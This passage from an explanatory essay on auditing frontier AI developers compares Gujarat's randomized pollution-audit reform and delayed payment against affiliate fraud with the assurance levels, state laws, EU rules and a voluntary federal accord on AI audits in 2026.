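4. In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

To measure accuracy, the researchers compared the auditor's reading *a* for each pollutant with the college's reading *b*:

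Δ = (*a* − *b*) / *s*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the colleges' readings for that pollutant. If an auditor reports 80 units, the college finds 110 and *s* is 60, then Δ is −0.5, meaning that the auditor made the factory look cleaner by half a standard deviation. The researchers averaged these differences across the water pollutants and across the air pollutants, and then took the average of the two.

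The remaining factories kept the old system. The colleges also repeated readings at some of these factories without telling the auditors, so the researchers could compare honesty under both systems.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a factory within the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, perhaps because a very clean result would have looked odd. The new system cut the share of false passes by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. The factories also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The dirtiest factories made most of the reductions. They had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, which could include cutting off electricity, for the worst offenders.

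In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm only with itself, so the new system didn't work simply by picking more honest auditors. Better pay doesn't fully explain the improvement either. Duflo and colleagues estimate that honest work cost an auditor an extra 26,000 rupees per audit, while the fee was only 21,000 rupees higher.

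The researchers tested the four parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the parts depend on each other. Without repeat readings, a factory could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen. If repeat readings were the only change, factories would still hire their own auditors, who would gain from a reputation for leniency. The results may not apply outside Gujarat's factories.

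Still, one can infer an AI version in which a regulator assigns evaluators from an approved list, developers pay into a pool, and a second evaluator repeats a fifth of the tests. In one way this should be easier than checking pollution, because an evaluator can run the same stored model again, while a factory's emissions change from day to day.

Finding enough evaluators would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, and far fewer organizations can competently test a leading AI model. If a developer knows it will get one of three evaluators, and all three hope to sell it other services, random assignment won't make them very independent. Many judgments about AI safety also lack a numerical legal limit like the ones for pollution.

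### When cheating stops paying

An accurate audit deters cheating only if cheaters stand to lose enough when caught. Edelman pointed out in *Delaying Payment to Deter Online Advertising Fraud* (2008) that if advertisers withheld only the unpaid commission of an affiliate they caught, the affiliate might as well try to cheat, since it would keep the money from every month it went undetected.

A simple condition shows how much has to be at stake. Suppose cheating gains an affiliate *g* in each period and the advertiser catches it with probability *p*. If caught, the affiliate forfeits the balance *B* that the advertiser still owes it, and loses the future earnings *F* it would have had from the programme. Cheating stops paying when

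*p* × (*B* + *F*) > *g*.

If *g* is $10,000 and *p* is 0.2, the affiliate must have more than $50,000 to lose. An affiliate that expects another $20,000 from the programme would need an unpaid balance of more than $30,000. If better detection raises *p* to 0.5, the total only has to exceed $20,000.

Edelman proposed paying affiliates later, which increases the unpaid balance and gives the advertiser more time to investigate. In his example, an advertiser has a 50% chance of catching a cheat within one month and perhaps an 80% chance within three.

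Suppose a cheat earns $10,000 a month in commission and spends $4,000 a month on traffic from an adware company. With monthly payment, the cheat expects to make $1,000 in the first month (0.5 × $10,000 − $4,000). If the advertiser waits three months to pay, the cheat expects to lose $6,000 (0.2 × $30,000 − $12,000), even though neither the fraud nor the rules has changed.

The payment delay also hurts honest affiliates, so Edelman suggests paying them a bonus for waiting and paying trusted affiliates sooner. He concedes that the method works poorly against cheats with very high profit margins. Cookie stuffers are probably an example, since an extra cookie costs them almost nothing.

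Payment terms varied widely in 2008. Amazon paid about 60 days after the end of the month, while LinkShare paid every week. Some networks offered weekly payment only to big earners, such as affiliates who made more than $5,000 a week. But high earnings did not prove that an affiliate was honest, since Hogan and Dunning were eBay's two biggest earners.

Edelman estimated that delaying payment by two to four months could eliminate more than 70% of fraud without reducing advertisers' profits, according to Chief Marketer's *How To Reduce Affiliate Fraud*. The estimate used data from a network with 4,357 affiliates in 2007. It comes from an economic model, not from a trial in which a network delayed payment. Edelman later published the model in *Deterring Online Advertising Fraud Through Optimal Payment in Arrears* (2009).

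Businesses that buy AI services could also delay payment, though Edelman doesn't discuss them. A company that pays for each resolved customer conversation could hold back part of the fee for 90 days to see which customers come back with the same problem. A benchmark score brings no payment to withhold, so the deterrent has to be something else, such as a fine, a lost contract or a published finding.

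### Four levels of assurance

An auditor who spends a day with documents the company selected can't offer as much confidence as one who spends months in its systems, but either could call the result an audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | Status in January 2026 |
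|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company, mainly about particular systems | The best existing practice, and the recommended minimum for leading AI systems generally |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, fewer of the company's own statements, and a wider look at risks across the company | Recommended near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Still fewer assumptions, across the company's relevant systems and processes | Not yet feasible |
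| AAL-4 | Enough evidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

By this scale, neither the best AI audits at the start of 2026 nor Tuzhilin's review of Google could rule out that the company had deceived the auditor. An auditor at a low level can still catch honest mistakes and careless claims, which may be most of the problem, but an AAL-1 audit cannot rule out deliberate fraud.

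For the higher levels, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and to see the inside of the model, records of how the company trained it and used its computers, and documents about safety decisions. For the most sensitive material, a few members of the audit team could read it at the company's offices under a strict confidentiality agreement, or an AI system could analyze it and pass on only a summary. In October 2026, METR published a review of OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents. OpenAI had given outside researchers deep access for the review.

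Audit findings will probably go out of date quickly, sometimes within days, because developers keep changing their models and the software around them. Each finding should therefore list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. This would deal with one weakness of an annual audit, which can approve a model that customers stop using a month later.

Their proposals on payment are less definite. They recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, that standard terms stop developers from shopping for a lenient auditor, and that people wait before moving between auditing and industry. They also call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Several of the authors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, and these would gain business if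 audits became common. But the paper also asks for a new body with the power to revoke auditors' accreditation, which an auditor interested only in business would be unlikely to request.

### What binds developers in December 2026

Three US states have passed similar laws for companies that train the largest AI models. The laws cover only models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, so a capable model trained with less computing power is exempt from all three. The heaviest duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

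California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and manages catastrophic risks. With each new model, the developer must also summarize its risk assessments and describe how far outside evaluators were involved, though it doesn't have to involve any, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It may black out trade secrets in these documents if it keeps the full versions for five years. Earlier California proposals included outside audits, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes, but the final law left them out.

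New York came closer to requiring audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a version of the act that required an independent audit every year and gave state officials access to unredacted safety documents. The final text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed that version and contains neither provision. It creates a state office to oversee developers and requires all large developers to help fund it. This resembles Gujarat's common pool, except that the money pays for a supervisor instead of auditors. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

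Illinois is the only one of the three that requires audits, and they don't begin until January 1, 2028. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor each year. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets all "materials reasonably necessary", including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer may stop the auditor from copying or removing documents or making notes.

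The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any important departures, assesses the developer's internal controls and lists the information reviewed. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must keep the full report for as long as it deploys a leading model, plus five years. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), no state body has an explicit right to see the full report.

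Some of the six terms are therefore missing or weak. The audit section doesn't require developers to keep their test transcripts, and it doesn't provide for surprise checks. The law also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so an auditor could compare a published test result with the original transcripts, but only if the transcripts still exist.

The bigger weakness is that the developer chooses the auditor and can choose a different one next year. The ban on paying by result is useful, but a strict auditor can still lose the next contract. Gujarat's old system had the same flaw, even though it limited how long a factory could keep one auditor, which the Illinois audit section does not. One advantage of the Illinois system over Gujarat's is that a lead auditor signs a report anyone can read, so a lenient auditor risks public embarrassment if something later goes wrong.

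The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose information directly to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out, whereas California requires public reports. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself or choose independent experts to do so, and it can request access to the model, including its source code. But these evaluations are discretionary rather than yearly, so a developer may never face one.

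The newest commitment is federal and voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. The agreement implements an accord they signed at the White House in September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until January 31, 2027, so the auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check against.

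| Rule | Who picks the auditor | Raw records the auditor can see | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | No audit required | None by right | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | No audit required | None by right | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | Developer | Whatever is reasonably necessary, perhaps without copies or notes | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
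| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | European Commission, if it investigates | Documents and access to the model, on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Developer | Apparently left to the company and its auditor | None, since the accord is voluntary |

The state fines are small for companies of this size. If the chance of discovery is 0.2, a $1 million fine deters only misreporting that gains less than $200,000. A developer with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest subject to the heaviest duties, takes in $1 million about every 18 hours. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, it would be €300 million, which at the same chance of discovery would deter misreporting that gains less than €60 million.

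Besides being fined, Cruise lost its license to carry passengers, and a developer with a bad audit could lose customers and government contracts. But customers and business partners don't always stay away for long, as Honey's return to Rakuten shows.

Only the state's attorney general can seek these fines in Illinois, as in California, and Illinois and New York expressly rule out private lawsuits under their acts, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. In advertising, by contrast, much of the evidence of fraud came out because an injured party sued and obtained the other side's records. A customer misled by a developer's safety report might still sue for fraud or breach of contract, but these laws would not help.

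An auditor can ask only for records it knows or suspects exist. Employees may partly fill this gap, because the people who ran a test know which results the company left out. California and Illinois protect employees who report serious risks and require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel. New York's law has no such protections, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

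### Cost, secrecy and box-ticking

Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* reports that some industry groups still object to the Illinois audits. Cost is a weak objection for companies this large. A hypothetical $5 million audit would take 1% of the annual revenue of the smallest developer that needs one. The law exempts small companies, which would have more reason to complain.

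The shortage of skilled people is more serious. An audit takes up time that the developer's safety staff could spend fixing problems, and the few outsiders who understand these models may not be able to audit every large developer each year. Brundage and colleagues admit that it will be hard to add auditors quickly without lowering their quality. Illinois has allowed until 2028, which may or may not be long enough. Starting with repeat checks of a few important tests would take fewer people than a full audit of every company.

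Developers also have good reasons for secrecy. Audit files could reveal trade secrets or describe how to get around a model's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues reply that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, to possible buyers and to security experts they hire to attack their systems. That is a fair answer for many documents, but some AI audit files might help someone carry out a cyberattack, which a financial auditor's files would rarely do.

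Illinois deals with secrecy by letting developers restrict what auditors take away, but this makes the audit hard to check. If the first auditor has no copies or notes, a second auditor can't see what the first one saw. By inference, hashes could help. If the developer agreed, the first auditor could calculate a hash of each file at the developer's office and take away only the hashes. The developer would keep the files, and the second auditor could use the hashes to confirm that nobody had altered the files.

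The charge that audits become box-ticking has the best evidence. Before the experiment in Gujarat, regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the audits were unreliable. The regulator didn't trust the audits, so it reviewed them only briefly. Industry then sued unsuccessfully to abolish them, arguing that the regulator wasn't following up on them.

Audits in Illinois could become a similar formality, because the auditor checks whether a developer has followed a framework that the developer wrote. A framework that promises "appropriate testing" is much easier to satisfy than one that names the tests, the passing scores and the number of attempts. The auditor must describe the developer's internal controls in detail, which may expose an empty framework, but the law doesn't require the auditor to assess whether the model is safe.

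Brundage and colleagues suggest a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They model it on the body that a 2002 law set up to oversee the auditors of US public companies. Duflo and colleagues recall that three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission also wanted that law to make companies change auditors regularly, but Congress left this out. So American companies still choose and pay their own auditors.

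Before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator could take away an auditor's certificate, but auditors still filed false reports. An oversight body would need to repeat some of the auditors' work, as the engineering colleges did. For AI, that would mean rerunning a random share of the tests on the same stored model and comparing the new transcripts with the old ones.
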